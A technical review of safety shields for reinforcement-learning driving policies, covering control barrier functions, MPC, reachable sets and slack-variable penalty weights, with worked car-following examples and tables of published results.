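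An MPC planner then computes the steering and acceleration for the next ten steps of 0.2 seconds. Two constraints protect the distance to the vehicle ahead and the sideways distance to vehicles alongside, and slack variables soften both. These constraints are also looser than those in the Hybrid Safety Shield. They let the car use up 80% of its margin in one step, so a 10-metre margin could shrink to 2 metres in 0.2 seconds. The Hybrid Safety Shield would still require about 9 metres. The planner covers only two seconds, less than a typical lane change takes.

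Shu and colleagues ran the system on a simulated three-lane motorway, with 100 one-minute runs at each traffic density. They counted a run as a success if it had no collision and the optimiser always found a solution.

| Method | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| LA-RL | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| PPO with attention | 94% | 22% | 2% |
| SO-DM | 32% | 3% | 0% |
| DRB-FSM | 29% | 10% | 2% |

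The 94% that PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, achieved in light traffic is not very impressive, because the car mostly followed the vehicle ahead and almost never changed lane. LA-RL made nearly four lane changes per run and travelled farther.

LA-RL failed in 16 of the 100 runs in dense traffic, although the paper's full title includes the phrase "safety guarantees". Shu and colleagues do not separate collisions from solver failures, but many of the 16 were probably collisions, because slack is meant to keep the problem solvable.

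They attribute the poor results of two earlier systems, SO-DM and DRB-FSM, mainly to the lack of slack. In dense traffic, those systems' planners often braked too late or found no solution. This explanation is plausible, but both systems also choose manoeuvres differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of slack.

An ablation, which changes one component and keeps the rest, comes closer. Shu and colleagues call this variant "less slack", but they actually reduced the penalty for slack, which made it easier for the planner to relax its constraints. They tested it in three harder settings with four or five lanes. The success rate fell from 97.5% to 90%, from 92.5% to 87.5% and from 80% to 77.5%, while the car drove slightly faster. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 runs per setting. If so, the differences amount to only three, two and one runs. The results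 are in the expected direction, since a lower penalty should lead to more aggressive driving, but they are weak evidence. They also don't show what would happen without slack, because Shu and colleagues never removed it.

### Testing each manoeuvre for a feasible motion

In the Hybrid Safety Shield and LA-RL, the policy first chooses a manoeuvre, and the lower layer then carries it out as well as it can. Alternatively, the lower layer can first report which manoeuvres it can carry out safely.

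Songyang Han, Fei Miao and co-workers developed an early version for connected cars on a three-lane motorway in *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach For Safe and Efficient Behavior Planning* (2020). The policy picks a manoeuvre twice a second, and a QP running 100 times a second looks for steering and acceleration that follow its path without breaking the safety constraints. If the QP has no solution, the system tries the policy's second choice of manoeuvre, then its third, and so on. The car makes an emergency stop only if every manoeuvre fails.

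In *Spatial-Temporal-Aware Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2022), the shield tests every manoeuvre before the policy chooses one. The seven manoeuvres are keeping lane and speed, changing left, changing right, braking, and three levels of throttle. For each manoeuvre, an ordinary controller computes the commands for it, and the shield solves a quadratic program to find the nearest commands that satisfy the safety constraints. If the program has a solution, the policy may choose that manoeuvre. For a lane change, the constraints cover the vehicle ahead in the current lane, and the vehicles ahead and behind in the target lane and in a further lane if there is one. The required distance allows for reaction time and for the difference between the two vehicles' braking distances.

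Testing the policy's first choice takes one QP if that choice is feasible, while testing every manoeuvre before the policy chooses takes seven. Hegde and Bouroche criticise the earlier design on similar grounds, because computing a path for every possible manoeuvre can require a lot of computation. However, testing every manoeuvre first lets the policy choose from the complete list of feasible ones.

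Zhang and colleagues tested their system in the CARLA simulator with a dangerous driver in every scene. The figures are the percentages of runs without a collision.

| Scenario | No shield | Shield | Shield, no communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, a car runs a red light | 20% | 94% | 44% |
| Motorway, a car brakes hard | 2% | 90% | not reported |
| Denser motorway, a car brakes hard | 0% | 78% | 48% |

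The shield made a very large difference, although the version without a shield was also trained without one. Communication mattered nearly as much. Without communication, the cars at the junction had no information about the red-light runner until it came into view, and a QP can't contain a constraint for a car that the system hasn't detected. The policy lost the same information, so we don't know how much of the drop was due to the shield. The result is still a reason for caution about the Hybrid Safety Shield, whose crash-free results all came from tests with perfect communication.

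Even with communication, more than a fifth of the runs on the denser motorway ended in a collision. Part of the reason may be that a feasible QP shows only that some command satisfies the constraints at this step. The car may still be unable to complete the manoeuvre, or even begin it. For example, the nearest safe command for "change left" might be to steer straight ahead and brake. The QP would then have a solution, so "change left" would stay on the list, but the car would not change lane.

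### When the car does not do what the policy chose

Suppose a car is stuck behind a slow lorry and another car is alongside in its blind spot. The policy chooses "change left", and the shield keeps the car in its lane. At the next decision the traffic has hardly changed, so the policy chooses "change left" again. It might do better to slow down and move in behind the other car, but nothing in its inputs indicates that the lane change is not happening.

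A car using the Hybrid Safety Shield could weave between lanes. The policy's inputs are the positions, speeds and headings of the cars, and do not include a signal that the shield has cancelled a manoeuvre. If the shield steers the car back from halfway across and the gap then reopens, the policy can start the same lane change again. Hegde and Bouroche do not report how often their rule cancelled a lane change, so we cannot tell whether this happened in their tests.

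The filter of Nageshrao and colleagues can swerve into the next lane to avoid an obstacle even when the policy has chosen to stay in its lane.

Blocking a lane change can also affect other software. After a merge, the Ford cruise control stops tracking the vehicle ahead in the old lane. If it stopped as soon as the policy chose "change left", a car that the shield was holding in its lane would accelerate towards the lorry in front. Nageshrao and colleagues avoid this by tying the change of target to the car's actual sideways movement.

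One remedy is to report the executed manoeuvre to the policy. This is easy in the design by Han and co-workers, where the shield replaces one manoeuvre with another and passes the replacement to the learning algorithm. Their later paper, *Shared Information-Based Safe And Efficient Behavior Planning For Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), adds a network with a memory of past actions and observations. If that memory includes the manoeuvres the car carried out, the network could learn to choose a different manoeuvre after the shield rejects one.

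Reporting back to the policy is harder when the shield only adjusts the steering by a few degrees, because the result may not match any manoeuvre on the list. Nageshrao and colleagues built the Action Translator to convert the corrected commands back into a manoeuvre. Acceleration needs little conversion. For steering, the component estimates whether the shield is preventing a lane change or starting one. During training, the policy receives a penalty that depends on how far the executed manoeuvre differed from its choice and for how long. For example, if the policy chose to accelerate, the penalty is large when the shield brakes hard for nearly the whole second and small when it brakes only at the end.

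A more radical remedy is to plan the manoeuvre and the motion together. *CoMoCAVs* (2025) describes systems that do this to avoid "irrevocable" manoeuvre decisions, which the motion layer cannot revise. But it also credits the separation of the two layers with making safety guarantees verifiable, and a combined planner would lose some of that advantage.

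## How are the hard motion constraints written and enforced?

Before a solver can use the rule "keep a safe distance", someone must turn it into a limit on acceleration or steering. Control barrier functions derive that limit from the car's motion over the next step or two, model predictive control (MPC) derives it from a motion planned several seconds ahead, and reachable sets derive it from all the positions the cars could reach.

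### The barrier condition

The starting point is a safety margin $h$, a function of the state that is nonnegative as long as the car keeps the required clearance. Requiring only that $h$ stay nonnegative would permit the projected action behind the lorry, which left the car with nothing but full braking. The barrier condition therefore limits how fast the margin may shrink:

$$h_{k+1} \ge (1-\lambda)\,h_k, \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1.$$

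The decay rate $\lambda$ is the largest fraction of the margin that the car may use up in one step. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a margin of 3 metres may shrink to 2.7 metres in one step and to 2.43 metres in the next.

*TTCBF* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) proves by induction that the margin never becomes negative. If $h_k$ is nonnegative, so is $(1-\lambda)h_k$, and $h_{k+1}$ is at least that large. The proof assumes that the controller finds an action satisfying the condition at every step, but a car with limited brakes does not always have one.

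Many papers state the condition in continuous time, as $\dot h \ge -\gamma h$, where $\dot h$ is the margin's rate of change. Over a short step of length $\Delta t$, $\gamma$ corresponds to $\lambda/\Delta t$. According to *CBF-RL* (2025), the continuous-time tools can be used directly when the step is small enough, typically 0.01 seconds or less. Driving shields often use longer steps of 0.04 to 0.1 seconds, so the discrete form suits them better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits that form to a 2017 paper by Agrawal and Sreenath.

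### Following another car

Suppose a car drives at speed $v$ behind another, with a gap $g$ between them. The rule is to keep a time headway of $\tau$ seconds plus a fixed distance $d_0$, so the margin is

$$h = g - \tau v - d_0.$$

Assume that the lead car holds its speed $v_{\text{lead}}$ during the step. The gap then changes by $(v_{\text{lead}} - v)\Delta t$, and an acceleration $a$ changes the following car's speed by $a\Delta t$. The next margin is

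$$h_{k+1} = h_k + (v_{\text{lead}} - v)\Delta t - \tau a \Delta t.$$

Putting this into the barrier condition and solving for $a$ gives

$$a \le \frac{(v_{\text{lead}} - v) + \lambda h/\Delta t}{\tau}.$$

The first term makes a faster car slow down towards the speed of the car ahead. The second term relaxes that requirement while there is margin.

Take $\tau = 1$ s, $d_0 = 2$ m, $\lambda = 0.1$, $\Delta t = 0.1$ s and a braking limit of 6 m/s². The car is travelling at 25 m/s, 30 metres behind a car travelling at 20 m/s. The margin is $30 - 25 - 2 = 3$ metres, and the limit on acceleration is $-5 + 3 = -2$ m/s². If the policy asks for +1 m/s², the nearest permitted action is −2 m/s², and the shield applies that. (If the limit came out below −6 m/s², no available action would satisfy it, which is the case that slack variables are for.)

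The policy's requested action would have left a margin of 2.4 metres, so it was not about to cause a crash. But it would have reduced the margin by 20% in one step, and the limit is 10%.

If the policy keeps outputting an acceleration of +1 m/s², the shield's braking rises to about 2.2 m/s² over the next few steps and then fades. The car settles at 20 m/s, 22 metres behind the car in front.

Assuming that the lead car holds its speed makes little difference over a tenth of a second. If the lead car brakes at 6 m/s² during the step, it ends up 3 centimetres further back than assumed. Allowing for this lowers the limit from −2 to −2.3 m/s².

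### What the decay rate changes

In this example the acceleration limit is $30\lambda - 5$ m/s². At $\lambda = 0.05$ the car must brake at 3.5 m/s². At $\lambda = 0.2$ the limit equals the policy's output of +1 m/s², so that output is allowed.

A high decay rate $\lambda$ makes the car brake later and harder. At $\lambda = 1$, the shield lets the car keep accelerating for four steps. Half a second after the start, the margin is gone and the car has to brake at 5.4 m/s². At $\lambda = 0.1$, the car starts braking at once, but never harder than 2.2 m/s².

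Xu and Alrifaee note that setting $\lambda$ too low or too high can leave the solver without a solution. Suppose the car is closing at 7 m/s instead of 5, again with a margin of 3 metres. At $\lambda = 0.02$ the condition requires 6.4 m/s² of braking immediately, which is more than the car can produce. At $\lambda = 1$ it requires almost no braking until the margin is nearly gone, and then 7 m/s², which is also beyond the car's limit.

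Published values of $\lambda$ are hard to compare directly because the step lengths differ. The share of the margin that must remain after one second is easier to compare. It is 35% in the example above, 61% in the Hybrid Safety Shield of Hegde and Bouroche, and only 0.03% in the LA-RL planner, which makes that planner's barrier very weak.

A low decay rate $\lambda$ slows traffic. Xu and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 in a filter that applies the condition to the smallest margin during a complete braking manoeuvre. None led to a collision. Only 0.1 slowed the traffic, with 1.02 vehicles per second reaching their exits, compared with 1.20 at 0.5. The choice of $\lambda$ would matter more for safety in a filter that predicts only the next step.

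### Why limits on distance respond late

The headway term $\tau v$ also lets acceleration affect the margin after one step. Without it, the margin would be $h = g - d_0$, which acceleration affects only after two steps because it has to change the speed first. Hegde and Bouroche avoid this delay by correcting the speed instead. Xu and Alrifaee define the relative degree of a constraint as the number of steps before the control first affects it, which is one for the margin with the headway term and two for the margin without it.

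For a pure distance, the shield can compare the margin two steps ahead with the margin one step ahead:

$$h_{k+2} \ge (1-\lambda)\,h_{k+1}.$$

The acceleration appears in this inequality but has very little effect on it. At ten steps per second, 1 m/s² of acceleration changes the gap by only a centimetre two steps later. In the example, the condition would allow any acceleration up to 225 m/s², so in practice it sets no limit. If the policy held its speed, the shield would do nothing until the gap had shrunk from 30 metres to 7. It would then require 5 m/s² of braking from one step to the next.

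One remedy is to build a new margin that includes the speed. Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, does this with a high-order barrier function, which adds the rate of change of the old margin to a multiple of the old margin itself. For the gap to the car ahead, the new margin would be

$$(v_{\text{lead}} - v) + \gamma g.$$

It contains $v$, so the acceleration affects it at the next step. Each extra degree adds another function to the chain, and each function needs tuning. Xu and Alrifaee avoid the chain by estimating the margin several steps ahead with a truncated Taylor series, which needs only one tuning function. They tested this on a spring-mass system with relative degree six and on a robot in a cluttered corridor, so their results provide little evidence about driving.

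### A motorway's worth of constraints

Wang puts a complete set of constraints for motorway driving into one quadratic program, which finds the permitted acceleration and turning rate nearest to the policy's choice. Eight constraints keep margins from the vehicles ahead and behind, vehicles cutting in from either side, the lane or road edges, and the speed limits. Another 16 cover tyre grip. A car can't brake and corner at full strength at once, because its combined acceleration has to stay inside a circle. A quadratic program needs linear constraints, so Wang replaces the circle with straight segments that lie within it.

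Wang's margin for the car ahead compares braking distances:

$$h = g - \frac{v^2 - v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2b},$$

where $b$ is the maximum braking of both cars. At 25 m/s behind a car at 20 m/s, with $b = 6$ m/s², the required gap is 19 metres. Behind a parked car it is 52 metres. The headway rule in the earlier example requires 27 metres in both cases, so behind a parked car its one-step condition can approve an action after which the car can no longer stop.

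Wang tested the shield on recorded traffic from German motorways and in the traffic simulator SUMO, where the other cars react.

| Test | Policy | Collisions | Off road | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | Without shield | 3.07% | 0.70% | 83.36% |
| Recorded traffic | With shield | 0% | 0% | 93.22% |
| SUMO | Without shield | 0.89% | 0.04% | 88.01% |
| SUMO | With shield | 0% | 0% | 68.78% |

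The shield eliminated collisions in both tests, but in SUMO the car reached its goal much less often than without it. Wang trained the shielded policy with the shield on, so part of the difference may come from what the policy learned.

### Constraints over a planned motion

Written out, the MPC shield that Krasowski and colleagues describe solves this problem:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0 - u_{\text{nom}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i), \quad h(x_i) \ge 0, \quad x_N \in \mathcal{S}.$$

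Here $f$ is the vehicle model, $x_i$ is the predicted state after $i$ steps, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of safe states in which the plan must end. Limits on braking and steering apply to every $u_i$.

In the car-following example, an MPC shield that only had to prevent a collision would allow the policy's acceleration of +1 m/s². Even if the lead car immediately braked at 6 m/s² to a standstill, the following car could accelerate for one step and still stop about 8 metres behind it. The barrier shield intervened because its margin included a one-second headway, a stricter requirement than avoiding a collision.

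Planning to a standstill requires a long horizon. Braking from 25 m/s at 6 m/s² takes 4.2 seconds, or 42 steps, so the solver has to find 84 acceleration and steering values instead of two. The final set $\mathcal{S}$ allows a shorter plan, because the car only has to reach a state from which it could stop safely later.

Wang and Althoff use a plan of this kind in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*. Their policy outputs a two-second sequence of controls, and the shield finds the closest sequence that satisfies the constraints. At the end of the plan, the car must be far enough from the vehicle ahead to avoid hitting it in an emergency stop. If the car has changed lanes, it must also leave enough distance for the vehicle behind.

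Steering and speed interact, so planning them together would make the problem nonlinear. Wang and Althoff instead plan the speed first, then treat it as known when planning the steering. The safe combinations of position and speed also have a curved boundary, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Wang and Althoff replace the curved region with a polygon inside it, which keeps about 92% of the area and takes 2 milliseconds to compute. The shield doesn't allow a plan to end in the rest of the region, even though those states are safe.

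If the shield predicts a single path for each neighbouring car and one of them takes another, the constraints keep the wrong space clear. Errors in the model of the car's own motion are also a problem. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* that the optimisation usually can't include these errors directly when the system is nonlinear.

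Computing time may become less of an obstacle. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the explicit vehicle model with a quadratic program whose parameters are learned. On benchmark tasks, this filter needed substantially less computation per step than conventional predictive filters. Extending it to uncertain systems and real platforms is left to future work.

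### Every position the cars could take

A reachable set contains every state that a system can get to within a given time. The shield computes all the road that a neighbouring car could occupy. Suppose that car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s². Its possible positions span 2.9 metres after 0.8 seconds and 18 metres after 2 seconds. The shield keeps its own car out of the whole area, so it does not need to predict what the other driver will do.

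The shield also computes where each possible action would take its own car. At 25 m/s, a car with constant acceleration $a$ travels $20 + 0.32a$ metres in 0.8 seconds. If another vehicle could by then be anywhere beyond 19 metres, the acceleration must be at most −3.1 m/s². If model and sensor errors could make the prediction wrong by 0.1 metres, the limit tightens to −3.4 m/s².

Kochdumper and colleagues do this for steering and acceleration together. They describe the sets with polynomial zonotopes, shapes in which each point is a polynomial of a few factors between −1 and 1. The same factors describe the action, so a limit on position becomes a limit on the action. A car can avoid an obstacle by staying behind it, ahead of it, or to one side. A quadratic program can't express "or", so the solver uses extra integer variables to choose an option. These mixed-integer problems can be slow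 to solve, so the researchers simplify the sets and compute them in advance. The driving test needed only 60 stored sets because a car's dynamics don't depend on its position or heading.

They tested the shield on 2,000 traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of motion-planning benchmarks.

| | Collisions | Goal reached | Average optimisation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without shield | 10 (0.5%) | 95.35% | – |
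| With shield | 0 | 96.25% | 0.043 s |

The same policy, trained without the shield, drove in both cases, so this comparison isolates the shield's effect better than Wang's does. With the shield, the car also reached its goal in 18 more scenarios, so the shield did not make it too cautious to arrive. The ten avoided collisions can explain at most ten of those additional arrivals.

The shield planned only 0.8 seconds ahead and replanned every 0.4 seconds. A car at motorway speed can't stop in 0.8 seconds, so the constraints alone did not rule out a later collision. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest adding a fail-safe planner or requiring each plan to end at a standstill.

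The shield also ran on a physical model racecar 51 centimetres long. The car hit an obstacle without the shield and reached the goal with it. The optimisation took an average of 0.14 seconds on the car's own computer.

Another approach, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, works backwards from collisions to find all the states that lead to them. According to Xu and colleagues, it gives the least restrictive filter, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If each car has five state variables and each variable has 100 grid points, the grid has $10^{10}$ points for one car and $10^{20}$ for two.

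### Comparing the three

The three constructions overlap in practice. For example, Wang and Althoff use reachable sets to compute where the car may drive and an MPC-style optimisation to find a motion through that space. The computing times below come from different machines, so only large differences between them are informative.

| | Barrier condition | MPC | Reachable sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | One or two steps | Usually a few seconds | 0.8 s (Kochdumper and colleagues), 2 s (Wang and Althoff) |
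| Average computing time | 5–16 ms (Xu and colleagues) | 112 ms for the optimisation alone (Wang and Althoff) | 43 ms with stored sets (Kochdumper and colleagues), 473 ms in total with sets computed online (Wang and Althoff) |
| Source of excess caution | Wide margin, low $\lambda$ | Pessimistic predictions, simplified final set | Predicted areas that grow with time |
| Kind of road | Needs margins suited to the road | Needs constraints suited to the road | Any mapped road, in principle |

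The version of the shield that Wang and Althoff measured took 473 milliseconds, which is too long to replan every 400 milliseconds as intended. They expect a version without the Python interfaces between its modules to be faster.

Wang and Althoff also compared Wang's barrier shield with their own shield, which uses reachable sets, on recorded motorway traffic. They used random actions instead of a trained policy and varied the planning horizon from 0.04 to 4 seconds. As the horizon grew, the barrier shield more often let the car cause a collision or leave the road. The reachable-set shield never let either happen. They conclude that reachable sets are better suited to long horizons.

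The comparison is limited evidence against barrier functions. Wang designed the barrier shield for a single step, and Wang and Althoff had to extend it to plan further ahead. Its predictions also assume that the vehicles ahead stay in their lanes and brake as hard as they can. In one of their examples, this prediction is adequate over 0.4 seconds, but over a full second it misses another car's lane change, which the reachable set includes. Wang and Althoff did not test a barrier shield with better predictions, which might have done much better at long horizons.

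The reachable-set shield's perfect score also excludes collisions attributed to other vehicles. In a separate test of the shield with random actions, such collisions ended 11.5% of the runs. In another 16.5%, the shield found no safe plan for the car's speed at the start. Those starting positions came from real motorway drivers, which suggests that the shield is conservative, although some of those drivers may have been following too closely.

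Wang and Althoff make the shield less cautious by assuming that other drivers mostly obey traffic rules. The area that the shield predicts another car could occupy then excludes lanes that car isn't allowed to enter and the space it must leave free for the shielded car. If a driver breaks one of these rules, the shield drops or adjusts the assumption, and the predicted area grows.

Wang and Althoff argue that barrier functions have to be designed for specific cases such as motorways, while reachability analysis works in arbitrary traffic, though their own experiments took place only on motorways. Xu and colleagues have since used barrier functions on their roundabout and intersection maps, with margins calculated from the exact shapes of vehicles and lanes. The one-step versions still allowed collisions there, but the version that predicted a complete braking manoeuvre did not, so the short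 horizon seems to have been a bigger problem than the kind of road.

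## What does a slack variable do, and how large must its penalty be?

When no available action satisfies the barrier condition, a shield with only hard constraints can't return a command, but the car still needs one for the next tenth of a second. A slack variable lets the solver relax the constraint and return a command anyway. The solver may also relax a constraint that the car could have met, so the penalty weight must be large enough to prevent this.

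### When no action satisfies every constraint

Xu and colleagues describe how vehicles merging or entering a roundabout in dense traffic approach each other quickly and end up close to one another or to a lane boundary. A vehicle may then be unable to satisfy a one-step-ahead condition with any acceleration and steering rate within its limits.

A shield can prevent some of these situations by acting earlier. *Enhancing System-Level Safety in Mixed-Autonomy Platoon via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) deals with a line of automated and human-driven vehicles. The automated vehicle's safety constraint is hard and can conflict with its acceleration limits, so the paper adds a second barrier condition that keeps the hard constraint solvable. In the car-following example from the previous section, with a one-second headway and a braking limit of 6 m/s², the corresponding rule would cap the closing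 speed at 6 m/s. Up to that speed, the car can satisfy the headway condition even with no margin left. But no rule for the shielded car can prevent another driver from cutting in and instantly changing the gap and the closing speed.

Constraints can also conflict. Suppose the car ahead requires an acceleration of at most −2 m/s², while a car close behind requires at least −1 m/s². The brakes can meet either constraint alone, but no acceleration satisfies both.

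Slack can help when a constraint is set incorrectly. Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026), in *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control*, replace the last layer of a trained driving policy with an MPC planner. The planner must keep the car outside an ellipse around each neighbouring car, assuming that the neighbour keeps its velocity. The solver can only handle straight boundaries, so it replaces the edge of the ellipse with a straight line, which also excludes free road on either side. The planning problem can therefore have no solution with the straight line even when it has one with the ellipse. They put slack on all the road and vehicle constraints, partly for the moments before an unavoidable crash and partly for constraints that are set incorrectly.

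### The softened problem

In the car-following example, the policy's nominal acceleration is $a_{\text{nom}} = +1$ m/s², and the barrier condition limits the acceleration to $c = -2$ m/s². The softened problem adds a slack variable $s$ to that limit and a penalty $P(s)$ to the quantity being minimised:

$$\min_{a,\,s} \; (a - a_{\text{nom}})^2 + P(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \le c + s, \quad s \ge 0, \quad -6 \le a \le a_{\max}.$$

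At $s = 0$ the constraint is unchanged. At $s = 0.5$ the car may brake at 1.5 m/s² instead of 2. The problem always has a solution, because a large enough $s$ permits any acceleration the car can produce.

The brake and engine limits have no slack variables. If they did, and keeping the required clearance took a deceleration of 10 m/s², the solver could return 10 m/s² with zero slack on the clearance constraint. The car would brake only at its limit of 6 m/s², and the clearance slack would not show the shortfall.

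Tyre grip is a less obvious case. In *A Differentiable Chassis Safety Layer for Intelligent Vehicle Motion Control*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026) keep the limits on steering angle and steering rate hard but soften the limits on tyre force. Their formula reserves part of the estimated grip, so a small overrun may only use up some of that reserve. A large overrun would make the tyre slide, even if the solver returns a solution. If driving or braking force alone already exceeds the permitted grip, their program substitutes a tiny positive number for the remaining grip so the calculation can continue. They point out that this does not make the manoeuvre physically possible.

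### Quadratic and linear penalties

A quadratic penalty, $P(s) = \rho s^2$, fits naturally into a quadratic program. In the example the solver sets $a = -2 + s$, so the quantity to minimise is $(s-3)^2 + \rho s^2$. Its minimum is at

$$s = \frac{3}{1+\rho}.$$

The slack is 1.5 for $\rho = 1$, 0.27 for $\rho = 10$ and 0.03 for $\rho = 100$. It shrinks as the weight grows but never reaches zero, even though the car could easily meet the original constraint by braking at 2 m/s². The slope of $\rho s^2$ at zero is zero, so a very small slack adds almost no penalty while bringing the action closer to the nominal one.

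The effect on the road can be small. If the policy keeps outputting +1 m/s², the car settles $22 - 1/\rho$ metres behind its leader instead of 22 metres. That is 21 metres for $\rho = 1$ and 21.99 metres for $\rho = 100$.

With a linear penalty, $P(s) = \rho s$, the first sliver of slack already costs $\rho$ per unit. The minimum is at

$$s = \max\left(0,\; 3 - \frac{\rho}{2}\right),$$

so the slack is zero once $\rho$ reaches 6. That number is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the minimum cost would fall if the constraint were loosened slightly. With the hard limit at $c$, the cost is $(c-1)^2$, which is 9 at $c = -2$. Loosening the limit by 0.01 saves about 0.06, or 6 per unit. If slack costs more than that, relaxing the constraint does not pay.

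A penalty is called exact if the softened problem has the same solution as the hard one whenever the hard one is feasible. The standard reference for MPC is Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*. As Wu and Braatz (2024) summarise the result, the penalty is exact if its weight is finite and larger than the dual norm of the optimal Lagrange multipliers. A quadratic penalty would need an infinite weight to be exact.

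The dual norm depends on how the penalty combines several slack variables. If the penalty is $\rho$ times their sum, $\rho$ must exceed the largest multiplier, and if it is $\rho$ times the largest slack, $\rho$ must exceed the sum of the multipliers.

The exactness comes from the kink at $s = 0$, where the penalty abruptly starts to rise. Smoothing the kink makes the problem easier for some solvers but again allows a little unnecessary slack.

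### A weight tuned on ordinary traffic

The multiplier depends on the situation, so a weight that is large enough in one may be too small in another. Suppose a car travelling at 12 m/s cuts in 30 metres ahead, while the shielded car is still doing 25 m/s. The margin is again 3 metres, but the closing speed is now 13 m/s, and the barrier condition requires

$$a \le -13 + 3 = -10 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

The brakes can produce at most 6, so the slack must be at least 4. Full braking comes closest to satisfying the condition. With a linear penalty, however, the solver chooses $a = 1 - \rho/2$ until $\rho$ reaches 14, and only then brakes fully.

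| Penalty | Weight $\rho$ | Acceleration behind the car at 20 m/s | Acceleration after the cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 | −0.5 m/s² | −4.5 m/s² |
| Quadratic | 10 | −1.73 m/s² | −6 m/s² |
| Quadratic | 100 | −1.97 m/s² | −6 m/s² |
| Linear | 2 | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| Linear | 6 | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² |
| Linear | 14 | −2 m/s² | −6 m/s² |

The linear weight of 6 works perfectly in ordinary following, but after the cut-in it makes the car brake at only 2 m/s². If the policy keeps outputting +1 m/s² and the other car holds its speed, the shielded car hits it about three seconds later, still travelling 7 m/s faster. Full braking from the start would have avoided the collision, slowing the shielded car to 12 m/s with roughly 15 metres to spare.

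The quadratic penalty does better in the emergency because its slope grows with the violation. At $s = 4$, the penalty rises by about eight times the weight per unit of slack, so any weight of 1.75 or more produces full braking. A quadratic penalty therefore discourages small violations weakly and large ones strongly, while a linear penalty has the same slope for both.

The linear and quadratic penalties can be added together. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* describes the linear term as the usual way to make such a penalty exact. In the example, $6s + s^2$ gives 2 m/s² of braking in ordinary following and full braking after the cut-in. It is still not exact everywhere. If the barrier condition required 5 m/s² of braking, which the brakes can deliver, the shield would apply only 3.5 m/s².

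With one constraint, a single linear weight can be large enough for every situation. The multiplier is $2(a_{\text{nom}} - c)$, and the constraint is feasible only for $c \ge -6$. If the policy can request at most 3 m/s², the multiplier never exceeds $2 \times (3 + 6) = 18$. A weight above 18 is therefore exact whenever the constraint is feasible, and it produces full braking whenever the constraint is infeasible.

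There is no equally simple bound for a shield with steering and two dozen constraints. The multipliers can become very large when the constraints leave only a narrow set of actions, as they often do just before the problem becomes infeasible. Tests in normal traffic contain few such moments, so a weight that is too small may pass them.

With one constraint and a sufficient penalty weight, a softened shield does no more than a much simpler rule, used in several earlier designs, of braking fully when the problem has no solution. Slack is more useful when there are several constraints and only some of them cannot be satisfied, because the solver can still satisfy the others. For example, with one car ahead and another close behind, an emergency stop at 6 m/s² would badly violate the rear constraint, while a deceleration between 1 and 2 m/s² would come within 1 m/s² of satisfying both.

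### Published weights and their units

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, put the slack directly in the barrier condition. Their program looks for the smallest correction $\Delta$ to the policy's action $u_{\text{nom}}$. Without the terms for model uncertainty, it is

$$\min_{\Delta,\,\sigma} \; \lVert \Delta \rVert + K\sigma \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_{k+1} \ge (1-\lambda)h_k - \sigma, \quad u_{\min} \le u_{\text{nom}} + \Delta \le u_{\max}.$$

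Here $\sigma$ is the slack and $K$ is its penalty weight. The actuator limits are hard constraints. Cheng and colleagues suggest a value such as $10^{12}$ for $K$ and report that the exact value hardly matters as long as it is very large.

The program as printed needs two repairs. It does not square the size of the correction, so it is not strictly a quadratic program. It also omits the condition $\sigma \ge 0$. With a linear penalty, a negative slack would then lower the objective, so the solver would make the slack as negative as the brakes allow. In the car-following example, any linear weight of 14 or more would produce full braking at every step, even with plenty of margin. A quadratic penalty would not have this problem, because it penalizes negative slack as much as positive slack. The program that Cheng and colleagues ran presumably avoids the problem too.

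Because the slack is part of the barrier condition, it also limits how far the margin can fall. Cheng and colleagues show this by adding $\sigma/\lambda$ to the margin, which turns the relaxed condition back into an ordinary one:

$$h_{k+1} + \frac{\sigma}{\lambda} \ge (1-\lambda)\left(h_k + \frac{\sigma}{\lambda}\right).$$

If the slack never exceeds $\sigma_{\max}$, the margin never falls below $-\sigma_{\max}/\lambda$. The cut-in requires about 0.4 metres of slack per step, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, so the bound is about −4 metres. The paper's version holds only with high probability, because the model of the car is partly learned from data. It also requires a limit on the slack throughout the enlarged set of states, but a sufficiently aggressive cut-in can exceed any limit chosen in advance.

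Hegde and Bouroche print a similar program for the Hybrid Safety Shield, but the slack appears only in the objective. As printed, a slack that cannot be negative has no effect, because the solver sets it to zero and the constraint stays hard. The program then has no solution for a car that cannot slow down enough. This is probably a misprint, since the accompanying text describes the slack as part of the safety condition. The shield's crash-free tests do not show which version was used, because a car that could always meet the hard constraint would have behaved the same under either.

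The weight required depends on the units of the slack. Cheng and colleagues' slack measures the margin, which is in metres in the car-following example, while the slack in the earlier calculations measures acceleration. At ten steps per second, 1 m/s² changes the next margin by 0.1 metres. The linear weight must therefore be ten times as large when the slack is in metres, which makes it 60 instead of 6 in ordinary following and 140 instead of 14 after the cut-in. Acceleration has only a tenth as much effect on the pure distance constraint in the previous section, so the same correction of 3 m/s² would need a weight of 600 there.

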